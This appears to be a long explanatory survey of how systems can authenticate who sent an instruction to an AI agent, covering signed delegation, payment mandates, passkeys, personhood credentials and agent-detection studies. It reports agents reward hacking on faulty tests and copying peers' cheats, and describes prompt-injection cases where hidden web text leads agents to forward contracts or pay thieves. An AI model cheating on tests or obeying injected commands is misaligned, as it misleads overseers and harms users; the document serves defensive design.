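A website's operator can recognise ChatGPT's agent and still not know which customer sent it or what she allowed it to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this information to two existing protocols, OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to her account on another, so that a calendar can read her flight bookings, for example. OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who she is.

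Their design uses three signed records. The field calls these tokens, though they are unrelated to the tokens a model reads:

- The user's ID token comes from the service she logs in with and identifies her.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for her. It contains references to the other two records, such as their hashes, along with any limits on the task and conditions such as an expiry time.

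Suppose a colleague's agent asks the owner's agent for the contracts. A delegation token could show that the colleague allowed her agent to request them until Friday, but not that the owner lets the colleague have them. The owner's software would still need its own access rules.

Agents often act through the user's own login, so a service can't tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends records that name both the agent and the user. Such a record would give the service reliable evidence that an agent delivered the request, but it wouldn't show whether the user dictated every word or left the decision to the agent.

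South and colleagues also conclude that stating an agent's limits in ordinary language is not reliable enough on its own. Users may find this easiest, but a phrase such as "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts, and a model may misread it or fall for a prompt injection. In their example, a user allows an agent to work on files about "projectAlpha" but not financial files. A model turns this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user checks and approves. Ordinary software then enforces the list, so someone who tricks the agent still can't make it open a forbidden folder.

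This still depends on the user noticing if the model puts a financial folder on the wrong list. Here too, users may confirm without reading, a habit South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue".

A delegation can also become outdated. If the colleague moves to another department, a token she signed last month may still pass the signature check even though she no longer has access to the contracts. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore checks an agent's authority against the organisation's current records each time the agent uses it. The protocol also reserves money against spending limits before an action goes ahead. Otherwise, two agents that share a $1,000 limit could each make a $700 payment at the same moment, because each payment is under the limit by itself.

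OAuth and OpenID Connect are widely used, but standards bodies are still working out how to adapt them to agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks industry and government how organisations should identify and control agents, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The paper sets no rules, but it received over 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November talk by Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

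### Payments with and without the person present

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, applies signed delegation to shopping. Its signed authorisations are called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for them. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to create mandates.

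If the user is present, the agent assembles a basket and the merchant signs the final list and price. A separate screen, called the Trusted Surface, shows the purchase to the user for approval. The resulting mandates contain a hash of the merchant's signed list, so the agent can't use them for a different basket.

If the person is absent, she approves conditions for a purchase in advance, such as the price of some shoes dropping below $100. These conditions go into "open" mandates, which also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key. The merchant and payment companies check the agent's signature and whether the purchase meets the conditions in the open mandates.

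AP2 therefore distinguishes between a specific purchase that a person approved and one that a machine chose within limits a person set. This is more useful than asking whether a human or a machine wrote the order, since a machine assembles it in both cases.

However, the signature used as proof of the user's approval may not be the user's. AP2 allows merchants to rely on a list of trusted agent providers, and in AP2's *Flow Examples*, the provider's key can replace the user's. The merchant then has proof only that the provider vouched for the user's approval. That assurance is only as reliable as the provider's login and approval process.

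Some conditions are also easier to enforce than others. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a request to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily check the number and the price, but someone has to decide which seats count as close. Before the user leaves, the agent must repeat what it expects to buy and get her confirmation. A merchant that is unsure what she wants can also require her to return and confirm.

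A dishonest or faulty agent might try to use one set of open mandates at two shops. AP2 forbids an agent to present open mandates again unless it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. But AP2 treats agents as potential attackers, so a rule that depends on the agent's obedience is weak protection. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that adds single-use enforcement to AP2.

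More than 60 firms backed AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, announced that it would develop specifications for agent payments from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as a foundation for further work, so the final standard could differ from AP2. OpenAI and Stripe have a separate protocol for agent checkouts, and Visa has one for identifying agents to merchants.

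### Content credentials in plain text

AP2's mandates travel between programs as structured data, but an instruction that someone copies from a document into a chat window usually arrives as text alone. Content credentials, which follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), are meant to keep a signed record of where content came from attached to that content.

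Photo and video files have room for such a record. Earlier guidance from C2PA listed text among the formats that did not and suggested storing the record separately, but C2PA has since added a way to hide the record in the text. The EU's code of practice requires only a watermark for plain text.

Constable and Hadley (2026) explain in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* that the method uses variation selectors, which are invisible characters in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to each character. There are 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so each selector can stand for one byte of the record. They wrote the paper in January 2026 as background for a discussion by Unicode's technical committee and made no recommendation.

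Software for this method is already available on PyPI. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* covers the text methods in version 2.4 of the C2PA standard, and its developers report that the invisible characters survive copying and pasting.

The invisible characters that carry the credential are lost when a person retypes the instruction or a model paraphrases it. A security filter that removes invisible characters to block hidden commands will also remove the credential. The method also suits long documents better than short instructions. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 64-byte signatures, so the signature alone would need 64 invisible characters, about three times the length of "delete the old backups".

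Even if the credential survives, it records the text's history and is only as reliable as its signer. It could show that a company's chatbot produced a paragraph, but not whether the owner had adopted that paragraph as her own request.

### Why the model can't check a signature by reading it

To check a signature by reading, a model would have to hash the exact bytes of the message, which it receives only as tokens, and then do arithmetic on enormous numbers without a mistake. Even then, a valid signature wouldn't prove that the owner sent the message, because an impostor can sign with his own key and include the matching public key. The model would also need to know, from a source other than the message, which key belongs to the owner, whether she has cancelled it, and which serial numbers she has already used.

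An agent with tools could run a program to check the signature, but text on a web page might still lead the agent to skip the check or use the wrong key.

Software outside the model can block a message that fails the signature check, without relying on the model. It can instead pass the message on with a label such as "signature valid", but then the model must decide how to act on the label. The model may misread it or accept an imitation, as models do with role labels.

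Checking the signature on an instruction doesn't protect an agent from commands hidden in the material it reads. Suppose the owner signs "Summarise today's email", and one of the emails contains a hidden command to forward the contracts. Her instruction is genuine and the agent needs to read the email, so checking her signature can't prevent the attack. Another check is needed when the agent tries to act.

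AP2 has such a check. The merchant must use ordinary deterministic code to compare the final purchase with the mandate. This comparison works well for an instruction like "spend no more than $100". It is much harder for "deal with my inbox", which gives the software no clear list of permitted actions.

### Tests of signed prompts

Early work on signing prompts used something closer to a password than a digital signature. *Signed-Prompt* (2024), by Suo, replaced permitted commands with strings that rarely occur in ordinary language. "Delete" might become "qzvk", and the application would then ignore the word "delete" on a web page. According to *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (2025), the program that encoded the commands was a specially prompted version of GPT-4.

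Suo tested a prompted model and a fine-tuned one on signed commands from users and unsigned commands from attackers, and reports that the fine-tuned model's defence was excellent. But an attacker who learned the secret string that replaces a command could use it in any message. The string also doesn't protect the rest of the sentence, so someone who could alter the message might change which files the agent deletes.

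Later proposals use cryptography. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) puts digital signatures on separate parts of a prompt, so that software can verify the boundaries between them. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, also protect the history of a conversation with a hash chain. In its basic form, each new entry gets the value

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, mᵢ)

where mᵢ is the new text, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous value and H is the hash function. If someone alters an earlier message, every later value changes, so software that has the correct latest value can detect the alteration.

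Rajagopalan and Rao combine this with signed records of how each prompt developed and rules about what agents may do. They report detecting 100% of attacks across six categories with no false positives. They also prove four theorems about their rules and conclude that even a hostile agent can't violate an organisation's policies.

The theorems are the more valuable result if the software enforces the policies outside the model, since they don't depend on guessing which attacks will occur. But they can't prevent harmful actions that the policies allow. For example, an agent allowed to email any supplier can still send the contracts to the wrong one. A hash chain has a similar limit, because it preserves a malicious web page as accurately as a harmless one.

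The 100% detection rate is harder to interpret. If a system catches all of 100 randomly chosen attacks, its true miss rate could still be about 3%, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Rajagopalan also works for MACAW Security, so a test by outsiders who could adapt their attacks would be more convincing.

### Stolen keys and lost signatures

A thief who copies the owner's private key can sign any number of instructions, and each will pass the check. Under Web Bot Auth, the only remedy is to remove the stolen key from the published list, and websites may keep using an old copy of the list until it expires. In Meunier and Major's example, websites may keep a copy for a day. If the agent's operator takes six hours to notice the theft, the thief could use the key for up to 30 hours.

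Meunier and Major suggest that short signature lifetimes can act faster. Short lifetimes limit someone who has copied a single signature, but they don't stop someone who has stolen the key, who can keep making new signatures.

The thief may be able to use the key without stealing it. If an agent can sign messages, hidden text on a web page might cause it to sign the thief's request. Storing the key in a secure chip would make it harder to copy but wouldn't prevent this attack. AP2's open mandates limit the damage, because the agent's signature is valid only for purchases that meet the user's conditions. A user's own approval is also vulnerable, since a compromised screen could show her $60 while her key signs for $600. AP2 therefore doesn't allow a language model to run the Trusted Surface.

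Signatures can also be lost or invalidated without any attack. An email program might check a signature and then pass the agent only the body of the message. A proxy, a server that handles requests on a website's behalf, might rewrite a signed part of the request, which would invalidate the signature. The proxy can check the signature first and forward the result, but the website then has to trust the proxy.

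Relays between agents create the same problem. If Sam's assistant summarises an instruction that the owner signed, her signature doesn't cover the summary. For the signature to be useful, the assistant would have to send the original as well, and the receiving software would have to act on the original instead of the summary. A missing or broken signature is therefore weak evidence of an attack wherever ordinary software often removes or breaks signatures.

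### The cryptography warning of December 2026

All of these systems assume that nobody can make a valid signature without the private key. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This cryptography includes encryption, which keeps messages secret, as well as signatures. The companies named no algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect signatures.

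The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The Web Bot Auth draft gives examples with RSA and Ed25519, and AP2 mentions ECDSA. None of these signature schemes is post-quantum. That is a good reason to build agent systems so that operators can easily replace the signature scheme, though it doesn't mean that any of the three is broken.

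Signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened one such scheme, HAWK, but affected no systems in use.

If someone broke a signature scheme that agents rely on, they could forge an owner's approval of any instruction, and her agent's software would accept it. Old approvals would also become less useful, because a merchant who produced a signed mandate in a dispute would need other evidence that it existed before forgery became possible.

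## Can a platform confirm that a human is present?

A program can use a signing key as easily as a person can, so a valid signature doesn't show that a person was present when the software made it. Platforms have other checks for human presence, from passwords to iris scans. These differ greatly in strength, but none is evidence of who chose the words of an instruction.

### Logins and puzzles

Logging in to an account is the weakest check. The visitor has to know a password or use a device on which someone has already logged in. Logging in takes a few seconds, and users usually do it only once because the website then stores a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sends back with each request. Anything that controls the browser can then act as the user. A thief who has her password can also log in, as can a program she has given it to.

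Many websites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles such as picking out the squares that contain traffic lights, to check that a visitor is human. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) reviews research showing that these checks are no longer reliable. One program passes every challenge in Google's reCAPTCHAv2 with no more attempts than a person needs. A study of seven solving services and six AI agents found puzzle-based defences broadly ineffective. Agents still fail some tests that require realistic interaction with a page, but programs have adapted to each new defence within months, while the puzzles have become harder for people.

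Even a puzzle that no program could solve could be passed to a paid human solver. By 2010, people were already solving CAPTCHAs for as little as a dollar per thousand. A correct answer may therefore come from a person who has never seen the instruction the puzzle is meant to protect.

### Typing, scrolling and mouse movements

A website can also observe how a visitor uses the page. This takes no effort from the visitor, but the website records her behaviour in detail.

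Many of these systems sort visitors into humans and bots, which leaves no category for an AI agent that operates an ordinary browser. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) tested two such detectors, which misclassified 39.1% and 34.5% of agents as human. If agents made half of all visits and the better detector classified every human correctly, about a quarter of the visits it classified as human would come from agents.

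The detectors did much better when the researchers added "agent" as a third category, identifying agents perfectly in all 30 runs on the same benchmark. However, the signal came from the software that controlled the browser, not from any sign of an AI's reasoning, so an agent using different software might not produce it.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven agents with 56 students on a website they built for the study. The agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. Both groups booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum post. The researchers ran each agent 1,000 times and collected 546 human sessions, then trained a classifier to name the agent or recognise a human.

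The classifier was scored by F1, which combines the share of its identifications that are correct with the share of cases it finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. It scored 0.82 using only the technical features of the browser and computer, such as fonts and screen size, and 0.9994 using only behaviour. Humans typed much more slowly and irregularly than any of the agents, and the agents scrolled in jumps. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

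Current agents are therefore easy to recognise in principle, but a widely used product still missed most of them. The classifier's near-perfect score may not last, because it was trained on the same seven agents it was tested on. Wang and colleagues also expect that future agents may behave more like people. The human participants were students, so the results can't show how often the classifier would mistake users of dictation software or screen readers for machines.

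Behaviour in the browser is evidence of who operated it, but the operator may not have written the text. For example, a person might paste a chatbot's paragraph into a form, or an agent might enter a message that its owner dictated word for word.

### Genuine devices

Device attestation uses a digital signature to confirm that a request comes from a genuine device. In Privacy Pass, a system that Apple and Cloudflare have deployed, a device maker vouches for a phone or computer, and an issuer then provides tokens that the browser can submit so that the user doesn't have to solve a puzzle. The user doesn't need to do anything, but someone with an unsupported device may still have to solve puzzles.

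Device attestation makes it more expensive to impersonate thousands of visitors, since the impostor needs access to genuine devices. But the attestation is the same whether a person or an agent is using the device, so it can't distinguish a laptop's owner from an agent running in her browser.

### What a passkey touch proves

A passkey replaces a password with a private key that stays on the user's device or in her password manager. When she creates the passkey, the device makes a pair of keys for that website alone and sends it the public one. Under the Web Authentication standard, a later login works like this:

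1. The website sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the address of the website that the user is visiting.
3. Her phone asks her to approve the login by touch, fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The phone sets two flags. "User presence" means that someone interacted with the device. "User verification" means that the device also checked a fingerprint, face or PIN.
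5. The phone signs this information, and the website checks the signature, challenge, address and flags.

In symbols, the phone calculates

signature = Sign(k, A ‖ H(C))

where k is the private key, A contains the flags and a hash of the website's domain, C contains the challenge and full address, H is a hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The fresh challenge stops a thief from reusing an old signature. The address stops a fake website from collecting a signature that would work on the real one, so passkeys are much harder to steal than passwords.

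The flags don't show which person used the device. The phone doesn't send the website the fingerprint, only confirmation that some accepted method succeeded. If two people have stored their fingerprints on the same tablet, the flags are identical for both. The website also depends on the device or password manager to set the flags correctly. Passkeys that sync between devices often have no attestation, so the website can't confirm what kind of device or program made the signature.

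In an ordinary login, the signed data doesn't include any instruction. Suppose the owner touches her phone at 9:00 to log in to her bank, and her agent submits a transfer from the same browser at 9:40. The signature is good evidence that someone was at the phone at 9:00, but it is no evidence that anyone saw the transfer.

The bank could ask for another touch before each transfer and calculate the challenge from the transfer itself:

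challenge = H(random number, "Pay Sam's invoice of $600")

The signature would then apply only to this payment. However, the phone's prompt usually names the website and not the payment, so the owner depends on the web page to show her the correct amount. Under Secure Payment Confirmation, a World Wide Web Consortium specification, the browser itself displays the payee and the amount and includes both in the signed data.

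The touch is then evidence that someone at her device approved a payment after the browser displayed its details. She may still have approved it out of habit, especially if her bank asks for a touch many times a day. Her agent may also have written the whole request.

### One credential per person

One person can create passkeys for a thousand accounts. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting this with a credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The system involves a user, an issuer and a service provider, according to the design study *Personhood Credentials* (2025).

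The issuer, which could be a government or another trusted institution, checks that each applicant is a real person and issues at most one credential per person. The person can then use the credential on many websites, and the websites can't link her visits, even if they compare their records with each other or with the issuer's.

Porcelli shows how a system could provide such proofs using the digital identity wallets that EU countries must offer by the end of December 2026. Each wallet holds a state-issued record that is unique to its owner within that country. Under his proposal, the owner would show this record to one issuer and receive a limited number of tokens to use on websites. The issuer would sign the tokens without seeing their contents, so it couldn't recognise them later.

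The toy RSA keys from the earlier example show how blind signing works. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The owner's phone needs a signature on its token, the number 4, so it picks a secret number, 2, and sends the issuer 4 × 2³ = 32. The issuer calculates 32⁷, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which is again 32. The phone divides this by its secret number and gets 16, the same signature the issuer would have made for the number 4, although the issuer has seen only the number 32.

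If issuer i gives each person kᵢ tokens per period, the number of separate visitors that one person can appear to be on a website in that period is

N ≤ Σ kᵢ

where the sum covers all the issuers that the website accepts. With three issuers and ten tokens from each, one person could appear as up to 30 visitors. The limit also assumes that the issuers are honest and that each can recognise a person who comes back for more. Current EU wallets don't ensure this, because a user can delete the pseudonym by which an issuer knows her and get another.

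A strict limit of one account per person would help against mass abuse. On Moltbook, where about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million agents, it would have cut the number of accounts by about 99%, but it wouldn't have shown whether a person or an agent wrote a given post.

The credential is less useful to an agent deciding whether to obey an instruction. A thief is also a real person and can have a valid credential. Because the credential is anonymous by design, the agent couldn't use it to check whether the sender was the owner. For that it would need the owner's passkey or signature, which would be better evidence of authority even without the credential.

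### World ID in offices and at concerts

World, a project that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded, already issues credentials based on this idea. A spherical camera called the Orb photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that she is human and has not registered before. She then receives a World ID on her phone. Porcelli cites World's own count of about 18 million registered people, roughly 0.2% of the global population.

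For concerts by the singer Ricardo Arjona in Guatemala, the organisers set aside tickets for people with a World ID, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps concert tickets from scalpers and bots as Credentials expand*. Because each person is limited to one credential, a scalper who wants many tickets has to find a different person for each account. That is a real obstacle even if the seller doesn't know who typed the order.

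World ID for Zoom tries to confirm something closer to presence. It became generally available to business customers on October 18, 2026 (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). The system compares the participant's face in the Orb's photograph, a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the participant's video. This could help against deepfakes like those used to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into transferring $25.6 million in 2024.

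But the badge stays active on the Zoom account for 24 hours after a check by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. The badge is therefore evidence that the right person passed a check recently, not that she is on the call now. Anyone who took over the account during that time would presumably have the badge too.

Adoption by financial firms is at an early stage. Bain Capital and VanEck Funds are among the first to try the Zoom tool, but World named no bank as a customer when it launched its wider set of products for banks. Some early partners, or their crypto divisions, had also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their interest isn't entirely independent evidence that the product works.

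### Exclusion and privacy

Any system that requires a credential can misclassify a person without one as a machine. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Some people may live far from an Orb or be unwilling to have their eyes scanned. A state-issued credential would exclude other people, including those without identity documents.

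Regulators have repeatedly objected to how World collects data. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea as places that have banned World or taken enforcement action. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered World's companies to delete the biometric data they had collected there because it found they had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency. A Philippine regulator reached a similar conclusion that October and ordered the company to stop.

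World says people don't have to give the company their photographs, and it now keeps the signed Orb image on the user's phone. This reduces the danger of a central database, but it doesn't resolve the question of consent. World offers to place Orbs in its customers' offices, where an employee may find it hard to refuse a scan her employer wants.

*The Orb's Eye*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, describes a further risk, that an authoritarian government could use such a system to track people across borders. A system based on blind signatures would make this harder, since the issuer couldn't follow people from site to site. But Porcelli acknowledges that in his proposal a state that ran the issuer would know who had obtained tokens. The state could also stop someone from getting more by revoking their identity record.

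### Borrowed and rented credentials

A credential can also end up with someone other than the person who registered. Idena, a blockchain project, verified people by making them take tests at the same time, but some then rented out their keys to people who controlled many accounts. In 2023, traders offered iris scans from people in Cambodia for less than $30, according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*. According to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, Worldcoin, now called World, said it was mainly concerned about the sale of verified World IDs rather than scans. It had detected several hundred cases of fraud.

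World has since added the selfie check it uses for Zoom. A buyer can't easily pass that check with a stranger's World ID, so it should make outright sales less attractive. But someone can still pass the check herself and then let another person or a program use the account.

*Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that the guarantees of such systems hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share their credentials and automated agents can't generate them. Price may also deter abuse that requires many credentials. At $30 each, a thousand would cost a spammer $30,000, but a thief trying to divert a single $6,000 payment would need only one.

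Privacy makes this problem harder, because if nobody can link a person's visits, nobody can notice that a hundred strangers are using her tokens. Porcelli's design therefore limits how many tokens each person can sell instead of trying to detect sales. A website also can't distinguish a token she sold from one she gave to her own agent. Porcelli intends the second use, so that people can send programs to websites on their behalf.

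### Agents in their users' accounts

More and more people have a legitimate reason to let a program use their accounts. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and on December 2 opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts its user connects.

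This weakens a login as evidence that a person sent a message. Suppose the owner writes 200 emails a month and her Dot sends another 800 from the same address. A colleague who receives one can be confident that it came from her account, but there is an 80% chance that the Dot sent it. If she connected the Dot through a separate permission such as OAuth, the email service may have a record of which messages the Dot sent, but that record would help only if it reached the colleague's agent.

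The stronger checks can't confirm that a user is present if her agent works in a browser where she has already logged in. The device is genuine, she touched her passkey when she logged in, and any personhood credential she has supplied is her own. If hidden text on a web page then leads the agent to order something for a thief, the platform receives the same evidence as it would if she had placed the order herself.

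Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World's new tools for banks include verification of AI agents. Such a check could show that an agent is acting for a person. A bank might find this more useful than knowing whether a person is present, but it would still need to know what the person had allowed the agent to do.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity has tested who counts as the visitor when an agent uses a customer's account. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for using the website. Comet's User-Agent text did not indicate that an agent was active, so Amazon could not use that text to block the agent.

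In a letter dated October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity was using agents to log in to customers' accounts without telling Amazon. Amazon sued in November, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store. The court relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. An appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case.

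On August 4, the appeals court cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity itself had accessed Amazon's computers. Smith reasoned that the user had accessed them with the Assistant's help, and that under the federal law the Assistant was "a tool, not a person". The court limited this conclusion to the facts of the case and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws.

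Amazon asked the court to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court rejected the company's latest attempt on September 10 and left the August ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

That ruling returned the case to the district court without a final decision on Amazon's claims. It also left Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. But to enforce such a rule against an agent that doesn't identify itself, Amazon would have to distinguish the agent from the customer whose account it is using.

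## What should a system do when the origin is uncertain?

An agent often has to respond to a request without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote it. How much that uncertainty matters depends on whether a human's request deserves more trust than a machine's.

### Reasons to favour human instructions

Companies often give employees enough access to do serious harm. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) argues that this arrangement assumes most people act in good faith, audits and punishment deter the rest, and people work fairly slowly. An agent can send thousands of requests in the time a person takes to write one, and the threat of dismissal or prison doesn't deter it.

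Mistakes can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade. Some agents worked in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of that gap could come from problems that made cheating more likely for every agent. But in a controlled comparison, adding one teammate's accepted cheat to the shared record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

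These results support limiting what agents copy from one another more than they support distrusting everything a machine writes. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. Warnings from agents also helped stop cheating from spreading, and agents that ignored other machines would have missed them. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after an honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after a second warning.

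Operators can limit speed and establish accountability without knowing whether a human or a machine wrote an instruction. A limit on payments per hour applies equally to an agent and a person using a script, and a signed delegation identifies someone who can answer for an agent's request.

### Reasons not to

A rule that favours humans would help a thief with a stolen account and block a colleague's authorised assistant. Human requests may well be safer on average, because a human thief runs a greater risk of arrest and can do less damage than a program that attacks thousands of accounts. But the owner's agent still has to judge each request individually, since one successful request is enough for a thief.

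A colleague's AI assistant isn't necessarily safe just because she authorised it, since hidden text on a web page may have taken it over afterwards. But an authorised person can also be tricked into copying a command and passing it on. An agent should therefore first check whether the sender has authority for the action, and use the instruction's origin only as evidence about the remaining risk.

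### When the odds justify acting

Suppose that following a legitimate instruction brings a benefit b, following a false one causes a harm h, and refusing brings neither. If p is the probability that the instruction is legitimate, acting brings pb − (1 − p)h on average. The agent should act only if

p > h / (b + h)

*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold, written in terms of how bad each of the two possible errors is. If the harm equals the benefit, p must exceed 50%. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, as it might be for a large payment, p must exceed 20/21, or about 95%.

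In the earlier example of 10,000 instructions, half of them machine-written, people had written only 55% of the instructions the detector did not flag. If we assume for illustration that every human instruction is legitimate, every machine one is false, and h = 20b, then acting on an unflagged instruction yields an average of 0.55b − 0.45 × 20b = −8.45b, which is a loss.

When machines wrote only 1% of the instructions, humans wrote 99.2% of the unflagged ones, which is above the threshold for obeying. So many flags were wrong that humans also wrote 95.7% of the flagged instructions, which is still above the threshold. The agent should therefore obey an instruction whether or not the detector flags it. With these error rates and stakes, the detector changes the agent's decision only if machines write between about 1.1% and 5.7% of instructions.

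The agent can also ask. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, study voice agents, which often overhear speech meant for someone else. They show that if a question costs the user effort κ, acting is better than asking only if

p ≥ 1 − κ / (b + h)

If κ is a tenth of b and h is still 20b, the threshold is 99.5%. The formula assumes that asking always yields the full benefit. If the instruction might be false and asking only prevents the harm, the threshold becomes 1 − κ/h, which is also 99.5% here. At 55%, asking then gains 0.45b on average if the owner always answers correctly.

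A model may not apply such a rule even if its estimates are good. Yamin and colleagues asked six small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) for a probability and a decision. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. They also rarely detected when the prompt omitted how bad an error would be. Larger models may do better, but an operator can avoid the problem by setting a harm level for each type of action and having ordinary software apply the threshold.

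### Attackers imitate what an agent trusts

The probability p can fall once attackers learn what the agent relies on. If agents start obeying requests that have some sign of human origin, such as casual wording, attackers have a reason to add that sign to their own requests. Once false requests have the sign as often as legitimate ones, it provides no evidence.

How many attackers fake a signal depends on how much it costs. An attacker who would gain V from a successful request, and who expects a faked signal to work with probability s, should be willing to pay up to sV for it. A signal therefore deters only attacks whose expected gain is less than the cost of faking it. Imitating casual wording takes one extra line in a prompt. Getting a signature from the owner's key might cost thousands of dollars, which would make it unprofitable to steal a $600 payment but not a $1 million transfer.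 An attacker who wants to cause damage rather than make money is harder to deter this way, because nobody else knows how much the damage is worth to him.

### Permissions that come from the owner's channel

A system can avoid guessing who wrote a text if its designers decide in advance what text from each channel is allowed to do. For example, text in the owner's authenticated chat window can grant permissions, while text in emails and web pages can only supply information.

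In outline, Du and colleagues' system, RATION, uses a model to turn the owner's request into limits before a task starts, such as which address may receive an email. Ordinary code then checks every action the agent proposes against those limits. If the owner asks the agent to send an acknowledgement to one customer, and that customer's document contains a hidden command to email an "auditor", the code blocks the email to the auditor.

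RATION assumes that the owner's request is trustworthy, so it offers less protection if she pastes the hidden command into the request herself. The command could then become part of the permissions.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, follows data more closely. Suppose the owner asks her agent to send Sam the prices from a supplier's website. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the work is split between two models and a program called an interpreter:

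1. A planning model sees the owner's request but not the website. It writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the prices and emails them to Sam.
2. A second model reads the page and extracts the prices. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. The interpreter runs the program and records which values came from the page. Before each action, it can check rules about where such values may go.

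A command on the page to forward the contracts has no effect, because the program contains no such step. However, whoever controls the page can still give Sam false prices. CaMeL also works poorly for requests such as "follow the instructions on this page", because the planning model has to write the program before anything has read the page.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences. The table shows some of their results on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and the newer DTap, in which an automated attacker writes the attacks. Progent and DRIFT check actions against a security policy, and Tool Filter limits which tools the agent may use. "Tasks done" is the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

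| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that worked | AgentDojo: tasks done | DTap: attacks that worked | DTap: tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 86.0% | 38.7% | 80.7% |
| Progent | 7.1% | 80.9% | 31.1% | 77.1% |
| DRIFT | 9.2% | 73.1% | 29.2% | 67.5% |
| Tool Filter | 3.4% | 34.5% | 11.2% | 29.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 42.5% | 28.4% | 68.7% |
| RATION | 0.0% | 83.6% | 16.5% | 80.4% |

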